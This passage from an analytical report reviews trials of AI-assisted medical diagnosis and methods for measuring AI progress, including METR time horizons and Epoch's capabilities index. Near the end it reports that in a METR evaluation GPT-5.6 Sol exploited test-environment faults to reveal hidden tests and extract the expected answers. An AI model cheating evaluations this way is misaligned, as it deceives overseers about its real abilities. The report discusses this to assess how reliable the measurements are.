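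Finally, Microsoft sells software to hospitals, so it has an interest in the outcome, and it built the test, the system and the Gatekeeper and recruited the doctors. OpenAI's o3 also graded answers that it had produced itself. Physicians who checked its grading found it slightly harsh, but they worked for Microsoft. Outside reviewers examined the methods before publication in *Science*, but reviewers do not repeat experiments. Microsoft plans to release the test as open source so that other researchers can rerun it. Conflict of interest is less of a concern in the study by Brodeur and colleagues, whose lead authors work at hospitals and universities, so the AI's smaller lead over doctors on emergency patients in that study deserves more weight.

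Microsoft's next study will take place at the same Boston hospital. Patients who agree will talk to the system while receiving their usual care. This will be the first time that someone who does not already know the diagnosis answers the system's questions. Researchers will compare the system's recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

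## Trials in which doctors and patients use AI for diagnosis

Most of the high diagnostic scores for language models come from tests in which researchers gave a model a carefully prepared case and graded its reply. In a clinic, a doctor or patient decides what to type, reads the answer and chooses whether to act on it. A mistake at any of these steps can prevent the patient from benefiting from the model. Researchers have therefore begun to run trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI.

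### Doctors with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial that prompted much of the later work. In late 2023, the researchers randomised 50 American doctors, about half of them residents, to use either their usual references alone or those references plus GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Each doctor had an hour for up to six unpublished vignettes, taken from the 105 cases that Berner's team had used in 1994. Brodeur and colleagues later tested o1-preview on the same vignettes.

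Doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of giving doctors GPT-4 runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better. Even an 8-point gain would close only about half the gap between doctors without GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone.

Goh and colleagues suspect that the doctors did not know how to prompt GPT-4. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the doctors got no training and could use the model as little as they liked. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists two other possible reasons: doctors may have stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested none of these explanations. Doctors who already used chatbots more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4 and the others gained nothing, but the groups were too small to support a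 firm conclusion.

A newer model would probably not have changed the result much. GPT-4 already did well on these cases, but the doctors failed to benefit from what it could do, so the finding depends more on how people use advice than on the model.

### Changing how doctors and AI work together

Doctors using AI have done better in other trials. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), also from Goh's group, tested GPT-4's help with decisions about treatment and further tests, with 92 doctors and five cases. In Google's trial on NEJM cases, described earlier, doctors also used the company's medical model.

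In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the six cases from 1994 with another 70 doctors. Instead of teaching the doctors to write better prompts, they put detailed instructions into a custom version of GPT-4. After the doctor and the model had each analysed a case, the model summarised where they agreed and disagreed and briefly criticised each diagnosis. Twenty-seven doctors saw the model's analysis before answering, while the other 43 answered first and could then revise their answers.

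The table shows the percentage of the gap between unaided doctors and the model that doctors closed by using the model. Doctors who did as well as the model alone would close 100% of the gap. The scores for the treatment trial and for Google's doctors with AI come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*.

| Trial | Model and release date | Published | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of lead gained |
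|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4, March 2023 | October 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh's group, treatment and tests | GPT-4, March 2023 | 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Google, NEJM cases | Tuned PaLM 2, May 2023 | 2025 (preprint 2023) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Custom GPT-4, March 2023 | 2026 | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
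| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Custom GPT-4, March 2023 | 2026 | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |

The shares are rough because the trials were small, but they vary too much to support a general rule that doctors waste a model's advice. GPT-4 alone did about as well in Everett's trial as in Goh's, so a stronger model does not explain why doctors gained more in Everett's. The new way of working probably helped. The doctors in Everett's trial also had more experience with such models. Only 6 of 70 had never used one, compared with 8 of 50 in Goh's.

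The result for doctors who saw the AI's analysis first is the more convincing of the two. Everett's trial had no separate control group, and its 75% baseline is the score of the 43 doctors before they consulted the AI. They scored 7 points higher afterwards, but some of them might have improved just by looking at the case again. The AI-first group's 10-point advantage comes from comparing randomised groups, and its confidence interval runs from 4.7 to 15 points.

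The scoring is another reason for caution. Both trials used a 19-point scale that gave 12 points for listing the findings for and against three possible diagnoses, and only 2 for the final diagnosis. A model that writes out every relevant finding in seconds has an advantage over a doctor who has noticed the same findings but is short of time. But longer lists cannot explain the whole benefit, because doctors also improved by about 15 percentage points on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score closest to a real decision, after a second opinion from the AI. Their decisions got better in 52 cases and worse in 12.

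Whether the doctor or the model answered first also affected the model's answers. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. When the doctor answered first, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the model had not seen the doctor's answers, this happened in only 3%. The model was instructed to ignore the doctor's views but apparently did not always do so. Repeating the doctor's diagnoses would make it less useful as a second opinion. One solution would be to have the model analyse the case independently but hide its answer until the doctor has committed to one. This trial did not test that arrangement.

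### Certified software that saved time but not errors

In September 2026 two news sites reported on ALLIANCE, a trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues described in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model system that European rules have allowed its maker to sell for medical use since March 2025. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), the researchers randomised 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, and had them diagnose three cases of rare inflammatory disease taken from published reports.

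The doctors first answered unaided, then again with either the AI software Prof. Valmed or conventional search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the share of correct first choices rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search tools. These percentages are consistent with an increase from 28 to 42 correct answers in each group. Doctors using Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for those using search tools.

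On its own, Prof. Valmed put the right disease first 33.3% of the time, no better than doctors with a search engine, so it could do little to improve their accuracy. The ALLIANCE result therefore has a different explanation from Goh's, where the model was much better than the doctors. ALLIANCE also used only three cases, so it is weak evidence of how Prof. Valmed would do across rheumatology.

Saving almost two minutes may be useful, but part of the saving could come from doctors checking less. The researchers saw signs that many relied too heavily on the software. Doctors using it were on average 57% confident in answers that were right 33% of the time. Doctors in the control group were overconfident too, so the software was not the only cause of overconfidence.

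A trial with medical students in the same specialty had a very different result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, published in March 2026, 68 students solved three cases with or without GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Students with the model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. They also did better than GPT-4o alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes or added something of their own. The cases differed from those in ALLIANCE, so the two trials cannot show which system is better. But they show that inexperienced users can gain a great deal when a model is good at their cases.

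### When the public asks a chatbot

Patients may not know which symptoms matter, as a doctor usually would. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how much this affects a chatbot's advice, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain, most without medical training, to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or treating themselves at home.

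The New Indian Express' *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* lists the chatbots as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in April or May 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of these chatbots or to a control group that could use their normal methods, mostly web searches.

According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, AI models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when researchers entered the whole scenario. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

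The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, the user seemed to be at fault in about half of the failures, usually for leaving something out. One person given the gallstones scenario mentioned severe stomach pain but not exactly where it was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

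Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and a bad headache, which together can be signs of bleeding on the brain. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who called it "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room. Another chatbot gave an emergency number with too few digits. Even when the advice was good, some people misunderstood or ignored it.

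Nearly all the loss in the score for naming the condition happened between the person and the chatbot, since the models had the knowledge needed. But the models chose the wrong course of action almost half the time even when given every detail, so better conversations could have fixed only part of that problem. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) concludes that developers should test such systems with real users before releasing them.

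Newer models may do better than the one in the study. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times*, whose article CNA republished, that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. This is the company's own figure, but asking more questions would address a real weakness. Bean argues that a chatbot should ask for missing details as a doctor would. Follow-up questions would not help people who ignore good advice. Goh, who was not an author, warns that people may describe their own symptoms differently from invented ones.

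### AMIE and the patients who were actors

Google's AMIE is a research chatbot that conducts a medical interview instead of waiting for the user to volunteer the important facts. Researchers have repeatedly compared it with primary care doctors by having both interview actors playing patients, over text chat.

| AMIE study | Model and release date | What it measured | Doctors | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
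| 2025 | Tuned PaLM 2, May 2023 | Right diagnosis among the top three | 76% | 90% |
| 2026 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | The same, with images and documents | 68% | 80% |
| 2026 | Tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, May 2024 | Appropriate management plan at first visit | 72% | 95% |

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, the source of these figures, cautions that the doctors were not used to text chat and could not examine patients or hear their tone of voice.

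AMIE's results suggest that a model can obtain the kind of information Bean's participants left out, at least from an actor who has learned a case. But AMIE's diagnostic scores are based on the diseases it lists, whereas Bean's team scored what people concluded after the conversation. A patient could give AMIE every relevant fact, receive the right diagnosis and still decide to stay at home. Tests with actors also cannot show whether patients who use AMIE get better.

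### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has gone further than these studies by testing AI during ordinary visits. Its first decision-support software used fixed rules to remind clinicians what to do for common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that these rules could not cover the variety of patients who came in. Penda then tried an early language model assistant and later developed AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o.

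AI Consult checks the clinician's notes in the background and shows a green signal if it finds no problem, a yellow one if it has advice, and a red one to warn of something critical. The clinician does not have to think of a question or write a prompt, which avoids one of the suspected problems in Goh's trial.

The first study, which Penda ran with OpenAI, appeared in July 2025 and covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. However, patients did not report significantly better outcomes.

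Clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of the critical alerts, and Penda's managers had to track ignored alerts and coach clinicians to respond. Two patients died during the study, and both deaths might have been prevented if staff had followed the alerts. In one case, staff had ignored several red alerts.

The median visit also took longer with AI Consult, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. At that pace, a clinician working eight hours without a break would see about 29 patients instead of 37. The managers of a clinic with a long queue might not think the fall in errors was worth seeing fewer patients.

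A randomised trial of nearly 10,000 patient visits at 16 clinics followed in summer 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026) says the trial tested a separate system, AI Consult 2.0. It still used GPT-4o, by then two years old. In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinician Vyonne Njeri describes a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. She says she would otherwise have sent him home.

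Six Kenyan family doctors graded the notes and judged that clinicians with AI Consult made better diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that did not clear up, were 23% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI Consult cost four cents per patient.

A trial of this size can easily miss a real benefit when bad outcomes are rare. Suppose 1% of patients have a treatment failure without AI, and AI reduces that rate by 23%. With 5,000 patients in each group, researchers would expect 50 failures without AI and about 38 with it, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, more than the MASAI breast-screening trial enrolled.

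The better grades may also overstate how much care improved, because AI Consult points out gaps in the notes and the graders judged care from those notes. Some of the improvement could be in what clinicians wrote down. An alert changed what Njeri did for one patient, but a single case cannot show how often this happens. A newer model might give more accurate alerts, but staff would still have to act on them.

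### Whether doctors lose skill

Help from AI could also make doctors worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight possible ones on the screen. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before clinics adopted such software. After adoption, the rate in examinations without the software was 22.4%.

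Doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients out of every hundred, a large effect if lost skill was the cause. But the study was observational and included only 19 doctors, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The paper did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the searching. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

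Margondai and colleagues add that an earlier randomised trial found no benefit from the same type of software. That finding makes dependence less likely, although people can come to rely on an aid that does not improve their results. The colonoscopy software marks spots on a video, so even a firm result about it would not show what happens to doctors who use a language model to reason through a case.

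A better study would randomise doctors to several months with or without AI and then have all of them examine similar patients unaided. It would record withdrawal times as well as the number of adenomas found. If the doctors who had used AI found fewer, the cause would be much clearer than it is now.

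## Comparing rates of progress across domains

AI took about sixteen times as long to cross the human range in chess as it did on ImageNet or on medical licensing questions. The table lists the main cases and adds two games, draughts (checkers) and the video game StarCraft. The draughts dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), and the StarCraft dates from Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

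| Domain | Start | End | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956, beginner | 1994, level with the champion | About 38 | AI Impacts |
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the human record | 49 | AI Impacts |
| Go | Before 1987, beginner | 2017, top human level | Over 30 | Grace |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | About 20 | Korzekwa |
| ImageNet | 2012, untrained person | 2015, one practised annotator | 3 | AI Impacts |
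| Retinal photographs | 1996, just below expert | 2016, expert | 20 by the dates, "around ten" in the text | Johnson |
| Licensing questions | 2020, a little above guessing | 2023, expert | 3 | Jin and colleagues; Microsoft |
| NEJM cases | 1959 or 2023 | 2023, above doctors with search tools | 64 or less than 1 | Ledley and Lusted; Google |

The dates for the two added games are poorly supported. Arthur Samuel showed his draughts program on television in 1956, but part of the evidence that it played at beginner level is a story that IBM's share price rose after shareholders saw it. The program Chinook never won a completed match against the champion, Marion Tinsley. In 1994 they drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer.

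Korzekwa bases the start of the StarCraft period on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The period ends when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional 5–0, although that player had finished only about 13th in the year's championship circuit. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees with observers who thought AlphaStar won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any person can. A version limited to human speed might have taken longer to reach that level.

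### Do crossings now take one to two years?

Margondai and colleagues conclude that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or better in one to two years. One of their best examples is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the test appeared in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model 39%, but models passed the experts within about a year. Google DeepMind's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad rose from 28 of 42 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025. In 2024 its systems needed days of computation and experts to translate the problems into formal language, but in 2025 its model worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

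Some newer tests have lasted no longer. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles whose rules the solver has to discover, the best model scored 0.5% at the release in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the puzzles and 99.9% with software tailored to it, though only the higher score would count as nearly solving the test.

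The claim is about right for the time between a hard test's release and models outscoring experts on it, but not for the time from beginner to expert. On the licensing questions, models took between one and two years to go from the pass mark to the expert score, but about three years to reach it from near random guessing. Models also started partway up the scale on GPQA. With four options per question, a score of 39% corresponds to knowing about 19% of the answers and guessing the rest.

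A more serious problem is that the average crossing time leaves out skills AI has not yet mastered, some of which may take many more years. For example, Margondai and colleagues also discuss GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work such as reports and spreadsheets, on which human experts still won just over half the comparisons with the best model of 2025. Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

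### Sixty-six years or less than one

The estimated rate of progress on NEJM cases depends on the start and end dates chosen. The start could be Ledley and Lusted's proposal, INTERNIST-1 or the first language model. The end could be 2023, when Google's medical model beat clinicians who could use search tools, or 2025, when Microsoft's system first exceeded the 81% of diagnoses named by the invited discussants of 1982, who had done much better than the clinicians in the Google comparison.

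| Count starts at | Years to beat clinicians with search (2023) | Years to exceed the discussants' 81% (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, 1959 | 64 | 66 |
| INTERNIST-1, 1982 | 41 | 43 |
| First language model, 2023 | Less than 1 | 2 |

The last column is rough because the discussants had different cases and saw each one in full. Measuring how long computers took to become good at diagnosis means counting from 1959 or 1982. Counting from 2023 measures only how quickly language models improved after researchers started trying them on these cases. The shorter count is more useful for guessing what the next model will do, but it leaves out the decades of research that produced language models.

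### Who counts as a beginner

Crossing times are hard to compare because each field defines a beginner differently, even though a scale in years seems the simplest. In chess, the beginner is a novice rated about 800. For ImageNet, AI Impacts set the untrained level by trying the test with a few friends, who had no time limit and stopped when they lost patience. For the retinal photographs, the count starts with a program that was already close to expert level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an online research project, ran into the same difficulty, because developers often compare programs only with experts and leave no score for a beginner or an average person.

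Progress in chess would look much faster if researchers measured it the way they measure diagnosis, where even the weakest person tested has clinical training. AI Impacts quotes a rating of 2200 for professional level. Judging by their ratings in 1984 and 1997, home programs reached that level in about 1993, and they passed the human record in 2006. Going from professional to champion level therefore took about 13 years, compared with 49 years when measured from beginner level. That is still several times longer than the recent crossings, so the choice of starting level explains much of the difference but not all of it.

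### Turning test scores into Elo points

Another approach is to convert a test score into something like an Elo rating, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If p is the share of questions a model gets right, the equivalent is

points = 400 × log10(p/(1 − p))

The best MedQA score rose from 36.7% in September 2020 to 97.4% in June 2026. The odds of a right answer therefore rose from 0.58 to 37.5, which converts to a rise from −95 to 629 points. That gain of 724 points in less than six years is about 126 a year, roughly three times the 43 a year that chess programs gained between 1957 and 2006.

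MedQA scores can be converted correctly to Elo points, but the result is not comparable with progress in chess, because the same gain in accuracy is worth more Elo points as scores approach 100%. Going from 50% to 51.2% adds 8 points, while going from 96.2% to 97.4% adds 68, more than a chess program gained in an average year. A perfect score would be worth infinitely many points. The result therefore depends most on the last few questions, where MedQA is least reliable, since clinicians judged 7.4% of its questions unfit for use.

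Question format also affects scores. GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 90% on medical questions with answer options, but the same model scored 66% when the options were removed. That is a loss of 266 points, equivalent to two years of progress at the MedQA rate.

An exam also has no opponent. A chess player gains 100 rating points by doing better against other players, who vary in strength and whose own results set the scale. The points a model gains on an exam from a given improvement depend on how much the questions vary in difficulty. A small improvement can take a model from failing most of the questions to passing most of them if they are all about equally hard, but it raises the score only slightly if they range from trivial to nearly impossible. A fair conversion would have to estimate that spread in difficulty for each test.

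### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed:

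P = 1/(1 + e^(−β × log2(h/t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original study, β averaged about 0.6. A model with that slope and a horizon of one hour would succeed on about 80% of 12-minute tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

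A one-hour horizon means that a model succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that take people an hour. The model usually finishes much faster than people do, and its success rate varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR tested it on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

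### Horizons in nine domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to nine existing tests, ranging from competition mathematics to operating a computer by looking at its screen.

| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
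| Tesla's self-driving software | Calculated differently | About 20 months |

Models can be far behind in one domain and still improve there as fast as in others. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, the developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Such a weakness can make a model's horizon 50 times shorter than in mathematics. If each new generation of general models doubles the horizon in both domains, the ratio stays at 50. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, computer use would trail mathematics by just under two years, which is close to METR's estimate of about two years.

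The evidence that growth rates are similar across domains is weaker than the evidence that levels differ. METR had to estimate how long humans take on many of the tests because those times had not been measured. Where it had only a model's overall score, it also assumed that β was 0.6. It had very few tests with short horizons, so it could not tell whether AI usually catches up on skills where it is weak. Self-driving is the clearest evidence that it sometimes does not.

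The method also fails where longer tasks are not much harder. Questions about an hour-long video are only slightly harder for models than questions about a two-minute one, because the answer often depends on a few moments. On a test of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, which METR found surprising.

Time horizons are also a poor fit for NEJM cases. The doctors in Microsoft's 2025 study spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case, so diagnosis would count as a short task even though only 19.9% of their answers were right. For OSWorld, METR corrected for human failures by dividing the time people took by their success rate. The same correction would make an NEJM case a 59-minute task, or a 29-minute task if the doctors had worked at the same speed but got 41% right. The length of the task, and so the model's horizon, would depend on which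 doctors Microsoft recruited.

### The time horizon in 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated how fast horizons were growing. The table shows the doubling time in days.

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Growth was faster in recent years with either set of tasks, but changing the tasks shortened the latest doubling time by 20 days. The new set has 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Before the change, one of the method's main authors warned in a note for METR that the acceleration in 2025 could be partly an error if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low. The 2019 row provides little evidence about the new tasks because METR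 reused its old estimates for models from before 2023.

The best models then became too capable for the tasks, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating. METR's summary of that evaluation (METR, 2026) describes the model exploiting faults in the test environment to reveal hidden tests, and extracting source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those runs as successes would measure how well a model finds flaws in the test, but counting them as failures could hide its ability to do the task without cheating.

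METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to a secondhand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that models still fell short of people on open-ended work that needed judgement.

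Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models handle much shorter tasks in real companies than METR's trend suggests. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Both trends can be accurate, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while tasks inside a company often depend on wider context and lack such criteria. Hospital work is probably more like company work, because patients' records are scattered and most decisions can't be checked immediately.

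### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index places models and tests on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's predicted score is then

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Unlike the Elo conversion, the slope estimates how widely a test's questions vary in difficulty. A steep slope means the questions are all about equally hard.

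The researchers used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Two models need not have taken all the same tests. If one took tests A and B and the other took B and C, test B links them. These links put the easy tests that old models took on the same scale as the hard ones that only new models can attempt.

To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, so its predicted WinoGrande score is 83%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

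The index agrees fairly well with METR's measurements. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon in minutes was roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its index score. For GPT-5 this gives 181 minutes, between METR's old estimate of 138 and its new one of 214. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 annually, doubling it about every four months. Both measures rely on tasks with answers that are easy to check, so they are not independent evidence of real-world ability.

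The index's main weakness is that it compresses every skill into one number. Its formula underestimated Claude models' scores on a coding test and overestimated the scores of several of them on a test involving images. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a single factor behind models' scores on four tests. That factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% among those released from September 2024. The later group contained just four models, so the decline may be due to chance. If the decline is real, one number describes new models less well than old ones.

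Epoch publishes the index on a different scale, where GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, scores 167. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch (2026) reports for the period since September 2024. The index therefore shows fast but fairly steady progress among public models. Unreleased models may be improving faster. A newsletter article by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR report on the AI company Anthropic that estimates progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

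The index ranks only models and tests, so it cannot be used to calculate a crossing time. To calculate one, researchers would need people to take many of the same tests, and they would again have to decide which people to include.

### How the choice of tests makes progress look fast

Researchers rarely build tests that models already pass or seem decades from passing. The METR author quoted above says that, like most developers, METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. If test designers guess well, models will pass most new tests in one or two years, however long AI takes to master skills in general. This could account for much of the pattern that Margondai and colleagues found.

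Once models score near the top of a test, developers move on to a harder one. A recent example is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 2 November 2026. It covers 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 12%, and that every model scored zero in law. If models reach 90% by the end of 2027, progress on GDPx will appear to have taken about a year, although people have been writing software for finance and law for decades.

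Tests that a computer can mark automatically also favour the models, because companies can use the same kinds of task for training. A model can improve quickly by attempting such a task repeatedly and learning from each mark, much as AlphaZero learned Go. METR found that models did considerably worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 tests and found that 29 were highly saturated, including 14 in the top category, where the leading models are almost indistinguishable. Saturation can happen quickly, as 42.9% of tests less than two years old were already highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference could be due to chance, so age may matter less than one would expect.

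Keeping the questions private did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 tests did this, too few to rule out a benefit. Tests that required written answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Larger tests were less saturated, but the formula used to measure saturation makes that likely. Tests written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate.

Akhtar and colleagues included tests from AI companies' reports only if they appeared at least five times, which favours tests that companies like to publish. Their measure also counts a test as saturated when the leading models' scores are close together, even if those scores are low. Some of the 29 saturated tests may therefore be ones on which progress has stalled, rather than ones that models have mastered.

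### Why recent crossings are faster

More computing power certainly helped. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, an informal experiment with versions of the program Stockfish, attributes 30% to 50% of recent gains in chess ratings to hardware. But computers were also getting faster throughout the 49 years of the chess crossing, so hardware can explain the change of pace only if the computing power behind each system grew faster than before. That growth probably did speed up once large companies became involved, as it did when DeepMind took up Go, but the crossing times alone are not enough to separate the effect of money from that of better methods.

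A better explanation is that one general model can be used in many fields. People wrote INTERNIST-1's disease profiles by hand, and none of that work helped anyone build a chess program. Researchers could test GPT-4 on NEJM cases and licensing questions as soon as OpenAI had finished the slow work of training it. The crossing time for any one field does not include the years spent developing language models. Google also saved time on its retinal program, which was not a language model, by starting from a network trained on ImageNet.

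AI's recent crossings of expert level are not independent. When a single new model passes the experts in medicine, science and mathematics within a few months, that is closer to one event than to three. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 between models' scores on different tests. The figure is partly inflated because later models are better at nearly everything, but it is still too high to treat each test as separate evidence about the pace of AI.

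Narrow human ranges also explain part of the difference. Measured from professional level, the time chess programs took to cross the human range falls from 49 years to about 13, and the recent medical comparisons start from a similar level. Selecting skills on which models improved makes the remaining gap look larger than it is. Measuring that effect would require a list of skills that researchers chose in advance and tracked whether or not models improved. The speed-up is probably real, but comparing 49 years for chess with one to two years for recent skills greatly exaggerates it.

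### Grace's case for slow traversal

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, used board games to argue that AI usually takes a long time to progress from the level of poor human players to that of the best. Chess had taken about four decades and backgammon about two, and Go and poker seemed similar. Machine translation and self-driving were also improving gradually. The clearest exceptions were narrow or easy tasks such as arithmetic. She reasoned that general AI would combine many skills that improve at different times, so its overall performance should not rise much faster than the skills themselves.

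She also gave reasons general AI might differ. Progress in chess might have come mostly from hardware, while general AI might depend more on better algorithms or more training data. Human thinking might also benefit more from added capacity than chess programs, which gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. For people, she estimated the effect of doubling brain size. Human brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of about a third with intelligence, so a doubling would add about two standard deviations of intelligence, which she put at roughly 300 Elo points. She called the steps in this estimate problematic but suggestive.

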